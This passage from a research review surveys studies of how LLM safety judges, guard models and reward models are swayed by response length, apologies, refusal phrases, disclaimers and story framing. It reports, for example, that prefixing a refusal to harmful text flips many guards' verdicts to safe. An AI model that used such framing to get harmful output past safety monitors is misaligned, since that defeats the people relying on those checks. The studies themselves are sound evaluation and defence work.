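| Responses from the original dataset | 331 | 25.68 | 1.05 |
| Explanations of the harm | 352 | 70.53 | 1.09 |

The explanatory refusals were about four times as long as the stock ones, but their mean grade was the same. Across all 998 refusals, length had a correlation of 0.208 with harm score, so longer refusals received slightly worse grades, whereas a judge that rewards verbosity would give them better ones. The mean grades of the three versions don't rise steadily with length, so the correlation must come mainly from differences between responses of the same version.

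Few responses contributed to the correlation. The judge gave 96.3% of the refusals the safest grade, so only about 37 received a higher one. Based on the means in the table, those 37 averaged roughly 3, a grade for responses that engage with the request. So the judge apparently found something other than a plain refusal in many of these, although GPT-4o had classified them as refusals. The longer ones may have included more information about the harmful topic, in which case the correlation would reflect content rather than length itself. The range of lengths was also narrow, from 6 to 95 words, because the models could write no more than 100 tokens.

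Zhang and colleagues added a controlled comparison that paired each harmful prompt with a terse refusal and with a refusal padded with empty text. The judge gave both refusals a 1, the safest grade. Padding therefore brought no penalty, but the comparison couldn't have detected a benefit because the terse refusals already had the best possible grade. It also leaves open whether padding could improve the grade of a partly harmful response. Zhang and colleagues say only that they found no evidence of verbosity improving safety scores, and that their analysis doesn't rule out stylistic bias in general.

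Consistent with this, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found in a rewriting experiment, also on LLM judges, that changing the verbosity of responses moved win rates by less than 2.5 percentage points.

### The results on one scale

With every scale turned so that higher means more harmful, the results look like this:

| Study | Scorer | Reported relation to length | In terms of harm | Responses compared |
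| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Singhal and colleagues | Harmlessness reward model | About −0.3 with safety | About +0.3 | Responses to the same prompt |
| Shen and colleagues | Reward model for both objectives | +0.18 to +0.39 with reward | −0.39 to −0.18, but mixed with helpfulness | Responses to many prompts |
| Jiang and colleagues | Guard model | Unsafe responses longer | Positive, no coefficient | Responses to many harmful prompts |
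| Zhang and colleagues | LLM judge | +0.208 with harm | +0.208 | Refusals of many harmful prompts |

The correlation between length and score has the same sign for the three scorers that judge only safety, but not for the one that also rewards helpfulness. The sizes of the correlations can't be ranked, because a correlation depends on how much the lengths and scores vary in the sample. A set of refusals that nearly all have the same grade varies much less than a set that mixes refusals and full answers. The shared sign isn't evidence of a shared bias either, since an unbiased scorer could have produced it in each case.

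### What remains unknown about cost models

None of these scorers is a cost model trained with the two-part loss of *Safe RLHF*. Dai and colleagues' cost models are publicly available, but there appears to be no published analysis of whether their scores vary with length, or whether unsafe responses in PKU-SafeRLHF are longer than safe ones. Zhang and colleagues used one of these cost models to select training responses, but ran their length check on the LLM judge's grades.

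A cost model's scores on a mixture of refusals and harmful answers would probably rise with length, for the reason given in the worked example. The result for padded refusals is less likely to apply to cost models. An LLM judge would grade a terse refusal and a padded one both as 1, but a cost has no lowest value, so a cost model could give them −3 and −4, or the reverse. This difference would matter in training because lowering the cost of responses that are already safe helps a policy meet its limit on mean cost.

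## Do apologies and refusal phrases make harmful content score as safe?

Adding an apology or a refusal phrase to a harmful response makes most of the LLM judges in published tests rate it as safer, and makes some guard models classify it as harmless. The size of the effect varies widely between scorers. In these tests, researchers inserted a short fixed phrase and left the rest of the response unchanged, so a changed verdict is a measurement error. No one appears to have published a test of this kind on a cost model.

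Apologies and refusal phrases are some evidence that a response is harmless. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) reports that a language model without safety training often looks safe if it is forced to begin its response with a refusal, because the opening affects what the model writes next. A phrase inserted into a finished response can't affect the text already written, so it isn't evidence that the text is harmless.

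### Eleven LLM judges

*Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested 11 LLM judges from five model families. Safety annotators wrote 576 prompts about misinformation, self-harm, toxicity, sexually explicit content and child sexual abuse. The researchers arranged responses from several policies in 2,303 pairs. The main text describes three human labels per pair, but according to the appendix, the 1,152 pairs about child sexual abuse had only two, from specialists who agreed with each other 97% of the time.

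The study varied five features, which it calls artifacts:

- apology, a fixed opening that apologises and also declines the request
- authority, an invented source for the response
- halo, a friendly closing offer of further help
- verbosity, a wordier rewrite by the language model Command R
- position, the order in which the judge sees the two responses

In the altered-copy test, a judge compared a response with an altered copy of it and had to choose the safer one or call a tie. If the alteration has no bearing on safety, the correct answer is a tie. The result, called net preference, is the percentage of comparisons the altered copy won minus the percentage it lost. A score of +100 means the judge always chose the altered copy, and −100 means it always chose the original. Zero can mean that the judge called a tie every time or that it chose each version equally often.

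The win-rate test is closer to a real evaluation. A judge first compared unaltered responses from two policies, which gave each policy a win rate. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant then altered every response from one policy and measured how far its win rate moved. They did the same for the other policy and averaged the two shifts. In both tests, the judges saw each pair in both orders, except when position was the feature being tested.

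| Judge | Net preference for the apologetic copy | Shift in win rate from the apology, in points | Agreement with human labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 Turbo | +97 | +15 | 67% |
| GPT-4o | +83 | +13 | 68% |
| GPT-4o mini | +76 | +12 | 69% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | +67 | +10 | 66% |
| Llama 3 70B | +66 | +6 | 71% |
| Llama 3 8B | +48 | +12 | 66% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | +46 | +4 | 70% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | +40 | +5 | 65% |
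| Mistral Large | +39 | +1 | 68% |
| Command R Plus | −2 | +1 | 62% |
| Command R | −49 | −8 | 62% |

Nine of the 11 judges strongly preferred the apologetic copy. Command R Plus was almost unaffected, while Command R, a smaller model from the same developer, disfavoured apologies in both tests. Whether an apology helps or hurts a policy can therefore depend on the judge.

The shifts in win rate are much smaller because responses from two different policies usually differ in more than an apology. Suppose policy A wins 50 of 100 comparisons. In 35 of its 50 losses, its response is clearly more harmful, and an apology makes no difference. The other 15 are close enough for an apology to decide. Adding apologies to A's responses then raises its win rate by 15 points, to 65%, even if the same judge would always choose the apologetic version of two otherwise identical responses.

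A 15-point shift is still enough to reverse the order of two similar policies, and it is well above the noise. Between two runs of GPT-4 Turbo on identical input, 5.7% of its individual choices changed, but the win rates moved by only 0.5 points. The 1-point shifts for Mistral Large and Command R Plus are too small to mean much.

### Order, sources and verbosity

Position changed win rates even more than the apology did, by up to 29 points for Claude 3 Haiku. The closing offer of help changed them by no more than 2 points. An invented source never noticeably raised a policy's win rate and lowered it by as much as 8 points. That penalty isn't clearly a bias, because a false citation is itself a false claim and could make misinformation more harmful.

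Verbosity had little effect. In the altered-copy test, net preferences ranged from −25 to +8, and most of the judges that reacted preferred the less wordy copy. Earlier studies of general quality had found a preference for longer responses. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant attribute that preference to the extra information in those responses, and they instructed their own rewriter not to add any.

The judges' instructions may also have contributed. They included two solved examples. In the first, the safer response is the one that condemns the idea in the question, which could encourage a judge to credit disapproving language. The second compares a response with a longer version of much the same text and gives a tie as the correct answer, so the judges had an example of how to treat verbosity but none for apologies.

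### Agreement with people is not robustness

Developers usually check an LLM judge by measuring how often it agrees with human labels. In this study, Llama 3 70B agreed with people most often, 71% of the time, yet it had a net preference of +66 for apologetic copies. Command R Plus had almost no preference for them but shared the lowest agreement rate, 62%.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant explain how the two measures can give different results. If 80% of the safe responses in a human-labelled dataset contained an apology, a judge could agree with most of the labels just by looking for apologies. The dataset could not distinguish this judge from one that recognised harm. That would require harmful responses with apologies, or safe ones without them.

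Choosing a larger model does not solve the problem either. Larger judges usually agreed with people more often than smaller ones did, and in four of the five families, adding an apology changed the larger model's win rates less. But size made no consistent difference in the altered-copy test.

### Using a jury

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested three juries, each of which takes the majority vote of several judges. One used the larger model from each family, one used the smaller models, and one was a hand-picked set of Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. They chose those three for their agreement with people, their robustness, and the opposite position biases of Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. The hand-picked jury was the most robust and agreed with people 70% of the time, about as often as the best single judges, but it was still sensitive to apologies and position.

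A vote among judges can cancel opposite biases but not shared ones, and most judges share the preference for apologies. Suppose that Llama 3 70B chooses the apologetic copy in 66% of comparisons, Claude 3 Sonnet in 46%, and that both otherwise call a tie, as Command R Plus always does. The copy wins the vote only when both biased judges choose it, which happens in about 30% of comparisons if their choices are independent. If the same responses tend to mislead both judges, it can happen in as many as 46%, which is no better than using Claude 3 Sonnet alone.

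The researchers also picked this jury using results from the dataset they evaluated it on, so its advantage might shrink on new prompts or with other policies.

### Refusals in the training data of guard models

The altered-copy test shows which of two responses a judge rates as safer, but not whether it would rate either as safe. Guard models label a single response, so a change from harmful to harmless is easier to interpret. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, looked for such changes and for a possible cause in the guards' training data.

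They audited two datasets, WildGuardMix and GR-Train, and counted how often refusals of harmful prompts carried a harmful label.

| Response to a harmful prompt | WildGuardMix | GR-Train |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal, labelled unharmful | 10,651 | 19,636 |
| Refusal, labelled harmful | 0 | 114 |
| Compliant, labelled unharmful | 2,294 | 2,833 |
| Compliant, labelled harmful | 8,341 | 20,491 |
| Total | 21,286 | 43,074 |

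All 10,651 refusals in WildGuardMix are labelled unharmful, as are more than 99% of those in GR-Train. Labelling every refusal unharmful and every other response harmful would match 89.2% of the response labels in WildGuardMix and 93.2% in GR-Train, without considering what a response would help someone do. Feng and colleagues attribute this pattern to dataset developers often getting harmless responses from safety-trained models, which tend to refuse, and harmful ones from models without that training.

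Even if every label is correct, the training data may contain almost no responses that announce a refusal and then provide something harmful. A guard model trained on such data can treat a refusal as proof that a response is harmless and still perform well in training. Feng and colleagues call this the refusal-cue shortcut.

### Nine guards and two kinds of inserted sentence

Feng and colleagues tested nine guards from six families. Their main test set has 282 harmful responses and comes from the makers of WildGuardMix. Human annotators labelled the set, and *WildGuard* (2024) reports that its makers inspected every item on which a GPT-4 classifier disagreed with the annotators.

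The researchers added one of three common refusal phrases to the start of each harmful response. As controls, they instead started the responses with an announcement that the requested information follows, a neutral remark about safety, or an irrelevant fact. The failure rate is the share of all harmful responses for which at least one of the three phrases changed the guard's verdict from harmful to unharmful.

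| Guard | Training data | Failure rate with refusal phrases | Failure rate with control sentences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WildGuard 7B | WildGuardMix | 37.72% | 0.71% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | GR-Train | 21.71% | 4.98% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | Not disclosed | 18.09% | 4.61% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | GR-Train | 15.96% | 5.67% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Not disclosed | 8.87% | 4.96% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Not disclosed | 6.38% | 4.26% |
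| Qwen3Guard 8B | Not disclosed | 6.03% | 3.90% |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | Aegis2 | 5.57% | 5.28% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | Derived from Aegis2 | 4.93% | 3.55% |

The failure rate understates the effect on WildGuard's correct verdicts. WildGuard caught only 67% of the unaltered harmful responses, and those it missed can't count as new failures. The refusal phrases therefore reversed about 56% of its correct verdicts on harmful responses. This is comparable to a flip rate, although the phrases had three chances to reverse each verdict instead of one.

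The controls are necessary because adding any sentence can change a borderline verdict, and three attempts make this more likely. Llama Nemotron Safety Guard failed in 5.57% of cases with refusals and 5.28% with irrelevant and neutral sentences, so almost none of its failure rate can be attributed to the refusals. For WildGuard, the controls rule out the presence of an extra sentence as the explanation for its failures.

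The simplest refusal phrase changed Qwen3Guard 8B's verdict on only 0.35% of the harmful responses, while the neutral remark about safety, used as a control, changed it on 3.90%. Much of the effect on this guard may therefore come from any mention of caution.

GuardReasoner 8B also agrees well with people but has a weakness. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) uses it to measure harmfulness, after finding that it agreed with human labels on 95.1% of 2,250 responses, more than any of the six alternatives. Ordinary responses rarely combine a refusal with harmful content, so a benchmark of them can miss the weakness.

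### Other positions and other training data

The effect persists when the phrase comes in the middle or at the end of the response, where WildGuard's failure rate was still close to 20%. On a second test set, from the makers of Aegis2, its failure rate was above 50% in all three positions and reached 59.39% with the phrase at the end. Llama Guard 3 1B also failed most often with the phrase at the end, at a rate of 39.09% on that set. In the three families with a smaller and a larger guard, the smaller guard's failure rate was 6 to 7.5 percentage points higher on average.

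The two guards with failure rates of about 5% were trained on Aegis2 or data derived from it. Aegis2's developers added 5,200 synthetic safe responses, which include direct refusals, explanations of harm, offers of other help and changes of subject. With this variety in the training data, refusal phrases are a less reliable way to recognise harmless responses.

This comparison is only suggestive, because the guards also differ in their underlying models and training methods. Llama Guard 3 8B and Qwen3Guard 8B, whose training data are undisclosed, also had low rates of about 6% on the main test set, although Llama Guard 3 8B reached 23.86% on the second. A stronger test would train the same guard twice, with and without the added responses.

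### Disabling the components behind the shortcut

Feng and colleagues also tried to remove the shortcut from seven of the nine guards without retraining them. They left out the two with Aegis2 data because those had little to fix.

A guard contains attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and neurons, which process each position separately. For each guard, the researchers learned an on-off switch for every head and neuron while keeping the model's weights fixed. They used up to 300 cases in which a refusal phrase had changed a correct verdict, together with 75 ordinary refusals and 75 ordinary compliant responses. The components left on had to keep producing the correct outputs, and the ones switched off had to reproduce the mistaken verdicts when used in their place. A penalty kept the switched-off group small. The researchers then permanently disabled this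 group, which made up between 0.7% and 8.6% of the components, depending on the guard.

The mean failure rate on the main test set fell from 16.39% to 3.44%. WildGuard's rate fell from 37.72% to 2.85%, while the two GuardReasoner models improved less, to 11.70% and 8.51%. The switches were learned only from phrases at the beginning of a response, but the mean failure rate also fell with phrases in the middle and at the end, and on two other datasets, so the same components seem partly responsible in all these settings.

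A low failure rate alone doesn't prove that the repair worked, because a guard that never detects harm has no correct verdicts to lose. Disabling only neurons in WildGuard cut its failure rate to zero, but it then caught just 30% of harmful responses. With both heads and neurons disabled, it caught 72%, slightly more than the original guard.

The repaired guards also became more likely to call responses harmful. On average they caught 76.70% of the harmful responses, up from 71.63%, but their overall accuracy score, which also counts false alarms, stayed about the same. The published figures imply that the share of Llama Guard 3 1B's harmful verdicts that were correct fell from about 70% to 56%. Its failure rate with refusal phrases fell to 0.35%, far below the 4.61% that the control sentences caused before the repair. Some of the improvement therefore probably comes from a general shift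 towards harmful verdicts. Testing the repaired guards with the control sentences would show how much.

### Does a refusal phrase change the message?

A refusal phrase adds a claim to a response, so a scorer that reacts to it may be responding to meaning instead of tone. Zhou and colleagues found that their refusal phrase flipped about a fifth of one LLM judge's correct verdicts, but they concede that calling the phrase "style" is open to dispute.

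An experiment by Feng and colleagues gives this objection some support. They broke two refusal phrases into pieces and inserted the pieces one at a time at the start of WildGuard's test responses.

| Inserted text | Failure rate |
| --- | --- |
| End of the refusal sentence, without the refusal | 0.00% |
| Brief statement of inability | 4.63% |
| Full refusal sentence | 21.35% |
| Apology alone | 7.12% |
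| Apology and full refusal sentence | 37.72% |

WildGuard's failure rate rises as the refusal becomes more complete, so the model responds to the meaning of a refusal and not just to isolated words. But at least part of the effect comes from politeness. An apology alone, which doesn't refuse anything, caused ten times as many failures as the three control sentences combined, and adding the apology to the full refusal sentence raised the failure rate by another 16 points.

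Five of the guards also classify whether a response is a refusal. If a guard's harm verdict changed because it misclassified the altered response as a refusal, its refusal verdict should change too. When a phrase changed WildGuard's harm verdict, the refusal verdict also changed in 61.6% of cases, compared with 18.6% for Qwen3Guard 8B. A changed refusal verdict therefore can't explain many of the errors about harm.

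A response that contains a refusal can still be harmful. *Which Words a Model Fears* measures refusal and harmfulness separately, counting any statement of refusal as a refusal even if the requested content follows. Other researchers account for this with a single label. *SORRY-Bench* (2024) counts a response as compliant if it contains substantial content that fulfils the request. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) counts a partial refusal as compliance when the accompanying principles are concrete enough to advance the harmful request. Dai and colleagues' rule for safe labels likewise did not let a refusal phrase cancel a risk elsewhere in the text.

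People find mixed responses difficult to classify. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), annotators agreed on only 48.57% of partial refusals. But models generated those responses, and it may be unclear how much they helped the user. In a controlled comparison, the harmful text is identical in both versions. Zhou and colleagues had people check 145 items from their experiment, and the content was unchanged in all of them, although an author labelled the full set and the independent annotator saw only 40.

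The objection is stronger against the altered-copy test of Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, who assumed that the two copies were equally safe and reported no human labels for the altered ones. A person might also find the copy with a refusal marginally safer because it at least expresses disapproval. That could justify a slight preference for that copy, but it would not justify a guard rating a response harmless when it still contains all of the harmful content.

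### What this suggests about cost models

These results come from LLM judges and guard models, so they are a reason to test cost models but don't estimate the size of the effect in them. The guards were also vulnerable on BeaverTails, a dataset whose 14 harm categories Dai and colleagues adopted for their own labels. On that dataset, refusal phrases at the start of a response caused a mean failure rate of 17.00% across the seven guards that Feng and colleagues later repaired.

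The labelling rules could affect how much a scorer rewards refusal phrases. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which applies Safe RLHF to multimodal models, told annotators to give a bare refusal a harmlessness rating of 0 unless it offered some useful next step, and to reserve the higher ratings for well-reasoned explanations. A scorer trained on such ratings would be less likely to reward a refusal phrase by itself.

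The closest evidence on an actual cost model points to the opposite error, in which safe responses score as unsafe. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* reports that the cost model of Dai and colleagues is oversensitive to words associated with danger. In one published case, it scored a response as unsafe even though the response refused a request for government data and warned against the methods involved. Of 1,000 responses from a policy trained with Safe RLHF, the cost model marked only 94 as safe, while human experts confirmed at least 714 as safe.

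That study proposes a rival cost model, and it did not add or remove words while keeping the rest of a response fixed. Its figures are also hard to reconcile with the high agreement on safety labels that Dai and colleagues found on their own data. But if the sensitivity to warning words is real, the apology in a refusal could lower the cost while the description of the danger raises it. Whether the cost rose or fell overall would then depend on how the refusal was worded.

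## Do disclaimers, polite tone and list formatting change the verdict?

Disclaimers, ethical remarks and list formatting changed few verdicts in published tests. Retelling a harmful response as a story, or introducing it with a false context, had much larger effects on some scorers. These tests cover guard models and LLM judges but not cost models. There is even less evidence on politeness, because hardly any studies have varied it on its own.

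### Nine additions to unchanged responses

Zhou and colleagues took their 600 responses from JailbreakBench, a public collection of attempts to get harmful answers out of language models. Half were harmful and half were refusals, and they came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, Vicuna-13B and Llama-2-7B. The researchers wrote nine fixed texts to add before or after the unchanged responses. Six could make a harmful response look safe, and three could make a refusal look dangerous. Five of the nine only change the tone, while the other four also make a claim, such as that the material is for a university course.

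The eight judges were five LLM judges, two guard models and the rule that looks for refusal phrases. GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-Chat, Qwen-Plus and Claude Haiku 4.5 used a general grading prompt, and GPT-4o-mini also served as the fifth LLM judge with a shorter prompt that concentrates on content. The guard models were Llama Guard 4 and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. The table shows flip rates for four of the judges, with GPT-4o-mini using the general prompt.

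| Added text | Kind | GPT-4o-mini | Llama Guard 4 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | gpt-oss-safeguard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Added to harmful responses** | | | | | |
| Disclaimer: for education only, illegal to act on | Tone | 2.8% | 2.2% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Reflection on the ethics of the request | Tone | 4.8% | 3.6% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Imitation of step-by-step safety reasoning | Tone | 2.4% | 1.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
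| Moralising close: dangerous, never attempt this | Tone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claim that the material is for a university course | Claim | 1.0% | 12.3% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Refusal, then a switch to speaking hypothetically | Claim | 19.9% | 8.3% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| **Added to refusals** | | | | | |
| Lecture on the harm such requests can cause | Tone | 0.4% | 1.1% | 1.8% | 1.2% |
| Opening that names weapons and explosives | Claim | 0.8% | 0.4% | 1.8% | 0.4% |
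| Announcement that the requested information follows | Claim | 1.9% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.8% |

The flip rate is the share of initially correct verdicts that change. GPT-4o-mini correctly labeled 291 of the 300 harmful responses unsafe, and the added refusal changed 58 of those verdicts to safe, a flip rate of 19.9%.

Judges can also change their verdicts when they see the same text again. Zhou and colleagues measured this by having the judges score the unaltered responses three times, and they call the share of responses with inconsistent verdicts the noise floor. It was 0.5% for GPT-4o-mini, 1.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.5% for gpt-oss-safeguard. For DeepSeek-Chat it was 4.8%, higher than any of that judge's flip rates, so its flips cannot be attributed to style. The researchers could not rescore the unaltered responses with Llama Guard 4, so they estimated its noise floor at 0.3% from repeated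 scoring of altered ones.

Noise does not explain the largest effects. When the researchers scored each altered response three times and took the majority verdict, adding the refusal still flipped 18.2% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts. Adding the claim about a university course changed 11.9% of Llama Guard 4's verdicts on all three attempts.

The phrase rule's results are hard to interpret. As published, the rule marks any response containing a phrase such as "I'm sorry" as safe. But adding a refusal with that phrase to the harmful responses changed none of the rule's verdicts, so the version the researchers ran must differ from the published one.

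### Tone alone has a small effect

The texts that only change the tone flipped 2.1% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts and 1.7% of Llama Guard 4's, several times each judge's noise floor. The rate was 0.6% or less for every other judge based on a language model. Texts that add a claim flipped about three times as many verdicts on the same two judges, 6.2% for GPT-4o-mini and 5.3% for Llama Guard 4.

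Even the largest tone effect, from the ethical reflection, may not consistently make harm look safer. The reflection changed 14 of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts on harmful responses from unsafe to safe, but it also changed 5 from safe to unsafe. If changes in both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 6% of the time, and the researchers ran nine such tests for each judge. The reflection does clearly affect this judge, since GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict every time it scored the unaltered versions of the 14 responses.

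The judges also differed in their weaknesses, with the university claim affecting Llama Guard 4 far more than GPT-4o-mini and the refusal affecting GPT-4o-mini more. The refusal text declines the request and then presents the answer as hypothetical, and Zhou and colleagues did not test these parts separately. The 19.9% effect therefore can't be attributed to the refusal alone, although the tests of simpler apologies and refusals in the previous section suggest that it contributes.

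The two annotators checked 100 cases in which a verdict had changed and confirmed 90 as mistakes by the judge, which supports the interpretation that most flips are errors. In the other ten, JailbreakBench had wrongly labelled the response as a refusal when it contained usable harmful content.

### Additions can make a judge stricter

Adding a moralising close did not make any of the eight judges change a correct unsafe verdict to safe. Llama Guard 4 had missed 23 of the 300 harmful responses without the close, and it caught 16 of those with it. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 10 harmful responses it had previously missed when a disclaimer was added, and also 10 when text imitating safety reasoning was added. Neither addition made it miss any new ones.

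This may be because these texts draw attention to the harm. The moralising close says that the information is dangerous and that the response shared it, and the disclaimer says that acting on the response would be illegal. A judge that would otherwise overlook the harm could use these remarks as evidence.

Such changes affect the share of responses that a judge calls unsafe, which evaluations usually report, but they do not count towards the flip rate because the original verdicts were wrong. Llama Guard 4 called 277 of the 300 harmful responses unsafe (92.3%). With the same harmful content plus the moralising close, the total rose to 293 (97.7%). With the claim about a university course instead, 34 verdicts changed to safe and one to unsafe, leaving 244 (81.3%).

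A moralising remark could therefore make a policy look more harmful rather than less. Dai and colleagues' cost model is reportedly oversensitive to words associated with danger, which gives this some indirect support for cost models. No one appears to have tested it by adding a moralising sentence to a response and comparing the scores.

### A different grading prompt

The refusal flipped 1.7% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts with the shorter prompt, down from 19.9% with the longer one. The model and the responses were the same, so the difference must come from the prompt.

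The general prompt already instructed the judge to avoid this mistake by assessing content instead of tone and treating a response as unsafe if it refuses and then gives operational detail. But it also required the judge to decide separately whether the response refuses, and it listed more conditions. The shorter prompt instructed the judge to ignore tone, disclaimers and framing, and to consider only whether the response contained specific, convincing and actionable harmful content.

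It isn't certain which of these differences mattered. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) found that prompts with the same meaning can make a judge more or less strict. Its variants included small changes in how the prompt described the judge, for example as a safety "specialist" or an "evaluator". Comparing only two prompts can't separate the effect of the instruction to ignore framing from the effects of incidental wording. Testing several wordings of the instruction would help.

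The shorter prompt also wasn't better in every case. With it, the lecture changed the verdict to unsafe for 2.3% of correctly judged refusals, compared with 0.4% under the general prompt. This involved only six responses, too few to be sure that the prompt caused the difference.

This remedy is unavailable for a cost model, which has no grading instructions to rewrite.

### The ranking of policies was unstable

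Zhou and colleagues also ranked the four policies by how often each judge called their responses unsafe. Each policy ranked safest with at least one judge. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, Vicuna-13B ranked safest under the general prompt and least safe under the shorter one.

These rankings use the unaltered responses, so the added texts do not affect them. To test how reliable the rankings were, the researchers randomly resampled the responses 2,000 times and ranked the policies again each time. The top policy kept first place in 39% of the samples for DeepSeek-Chat, 70% for GPT-4o-mini with the general prompt and 98% for gpt-oss-safeguard.

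The harmful responses are a poor basis for ranking the policies because the researchers selected them for being harmful. With the general prompt, GPT-4o-mini classified 70 to 75 of each policy's 75 harmful responses as unsafe, so a few changed verdicts could reorder the policies. The added texts did change the order, but Zhou and colleagues don't attribute this to style, because sampling alone could have changed it.

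The same addition can help some policies more than others. The refusal flipped 39% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts on Vicuna-13B's responses and 26% on Llama-2-7B's, but only 8% on those of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. The rate also varied by subject, from 46% for disinformation and 44% for sexual content to none of the 17 correct verdicts on malware and hacking. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the judge is more reliable when the harmful content looks like code than when it is ordinary prose, which a framing sentence blends into more easily.

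### Lists, news reports and stories

Rewriting a whole response tests the effect of how it is written, which adding remarks to it does not. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) did this in *Know Thy Judge* with 50 harmful and 50 safe responses from a JailbreakBench dataset in which three people had labelled each response. A language model, Mistral Nemo, wrote three versions of each response, one as a list, one in the tone of a news report and one as a story, with instructions to keep the meaning, keywords and information.

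A human annotator labelled the rewritten responses without seeing the judges' labels. The annotator's labels matched the original labels for 100% of the lists, 99% of the news versions and 100% of the stories. In the annotator's judgment, therefore, rewriting hardly ever changed whether a response was harmful.

The four scorers were classifiers trained to recognise harm: WildGuard, ShieldGemma, Llama Guard 3 and a classifier from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. The table shows how many of the 50 harmful responses each one labelled safe.

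| Scorer | Original | List | News report | Story |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HarmBench classifier | 6 | 7 | 12 | 18 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 25 | 24 | 26 | 35 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| WildGuard | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |

Lists made almost no difference to how many harmful responses the classifiers missed. Stories raised the HarmBench classifier's rate of missed harm from 0.12 to 0.36 and ShieldGemma's from 0.50 to 0.70. WildGuard's rate rose from 0.02 to 0.12 in the paper's table, an increase of 0.10, or five responses, although the paper's text gives the increase as 0.12.

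Besides making these three classifiers less accurate, the change to a story reduced their false alarms on the 50 safe responses, from 11 to 7 for the HarmBench classifier, from 5 to 2 for ShieldGemma and from 6 to 3 for WildGuard. They became more likely to label any response safe. For Llama Guard 3, false alarms rose from 6 to 9. A narrative style can therefore make a classifier stricter or more lenient.

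### How much can 50 harmful responses show?

With 50 harmful responses, each one counts for 2 percentage points. The published totals also don't show which responses changed. When the HarmBench classifier's misses rose from 6 to 18, it could have missed the original 6 and 12 new ones or, at the other extreme, caught the original 6 and missed 18 new ones.

This affects how easily chance could explain the result. If the style made no difference, a changed verdict would be equally likely to go in either direction. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 0, in either direction, would then be about 0.0005. For 18 to 6, it would be about 0.02. The rise is hard to dismiss in either case, although it is the largest of 12 comparisons, which makes an extreme result more likely.

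The evidence for WildGuard is weaker. Even if five verdicts changed to safe and none changed back, the probability would be about 0.06. Its five extra misses may reflect a real effect, but establishing that would require a larger sample.

Eiras and colleagues note that some of the scorers may have seen this dataset or similar data in training. Testing more responses would not solve this problem. Familiar wording could help those scorers on the original responses, and any unfamiliar rewrite might cause errors.

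The rewriting may also have changed how harmful the responses are without changing their labels. In the published example, a response lists ways for a terrorist organisation to infiltrate a government agency. The story covers the same methods but adds descriptions of shadowy figures and whispered conversations. A person could call both versions harmful and still find the story less useful as a guide. A classifier that only decides between safe and unsafe would still be wrong to call the story safe. A cost model grades harmfulness on a scale, so a somewhat lower score for the story could be correct.

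In the same example, the original response was already a numbered list with bold headings, so turning it into a bullet list changed little. If many of the originals had this layout, the list test changed little of the formatting overall, and part of the effect of stories could come from removing the lists. A cleaner test would compare a list with plain paragraphs that contain the same sentences. This test would matter because list formatting affects preferences in general reward data, but no one appears to have published it for cost models.

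### Little direct evidence on politeness

No published study appears to have scored courteous, blunt and moralising versions of the same response with a harm scorer. The closest results are for single phrases. In Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's tests of LLM judges, a friendly closing offer of help barely changed win rates. An apology had a larger effect, but it also suggests a refusal, so it doesn't test courtesy alone. On bluntness, *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) found that one guard model's verdicts changed with how explicit a request was, but the paper tested requests rather than responses.

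*SteerRM* (2026) tests whether a general reward model favours polite answers. The researchers took pairs of correct and incorrect answers to mathematics and programming questions and had a language model insert small courtesies, such as "glad to help", into the incorrect answer while keeping its mistakes. If the reward model then prefers the incorrect answer more often, it is rewarding politeness over correctness. The same test could be adapted to harm scores by inserting the courtesies into the more harmful response of a pair.

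There is more evidence about positive tone, which overlaps with politeness. *SEAL* examined a reward model trained on Anthropic's helpful and harmless comparisons as well as other data. Higher scores are better, but they combine helpfulness with harmlessness. GPT-4 Turbo labelled the features of each response, and the researchers estimated how much each feature added to the reward with the other labelled features held constant.

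| Feature of the response | Estimated change in reward |
| --- | --- |
| Harmless | +2.09 |
| Helpful | +1.08 |
| Eloquent | +0.81 |
| One step more positive in sentiment | +0.77 |
| Contains an insult | −0.24 |

Sentiment could be negative, neutral or positive, and each step up added about 0.75 points. Going from negative to positive therefore added about 1.5 points, nearly three-quarters as much as being harmless. Most of this preference appeared without the harmlessness data, since an earlier version of the reward model, trained without Anthropic's comparisons, already added 0.59 points per step.

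These are correlations, and positive responses may differ from negative ones in ways that the labels did not capture. The researchers therefore rewrote a random 1% of the pairs, changing vocabulary and grammar but keeping the meaning. The reward model's agreement with human choices fell from 74% to 71%. Of the five features they tracked, only changes in sentiment had a statistically significant link to new errors. When the preferred response became less positive, or the rejected one more positive, the odds of a new error rose by about 10%.

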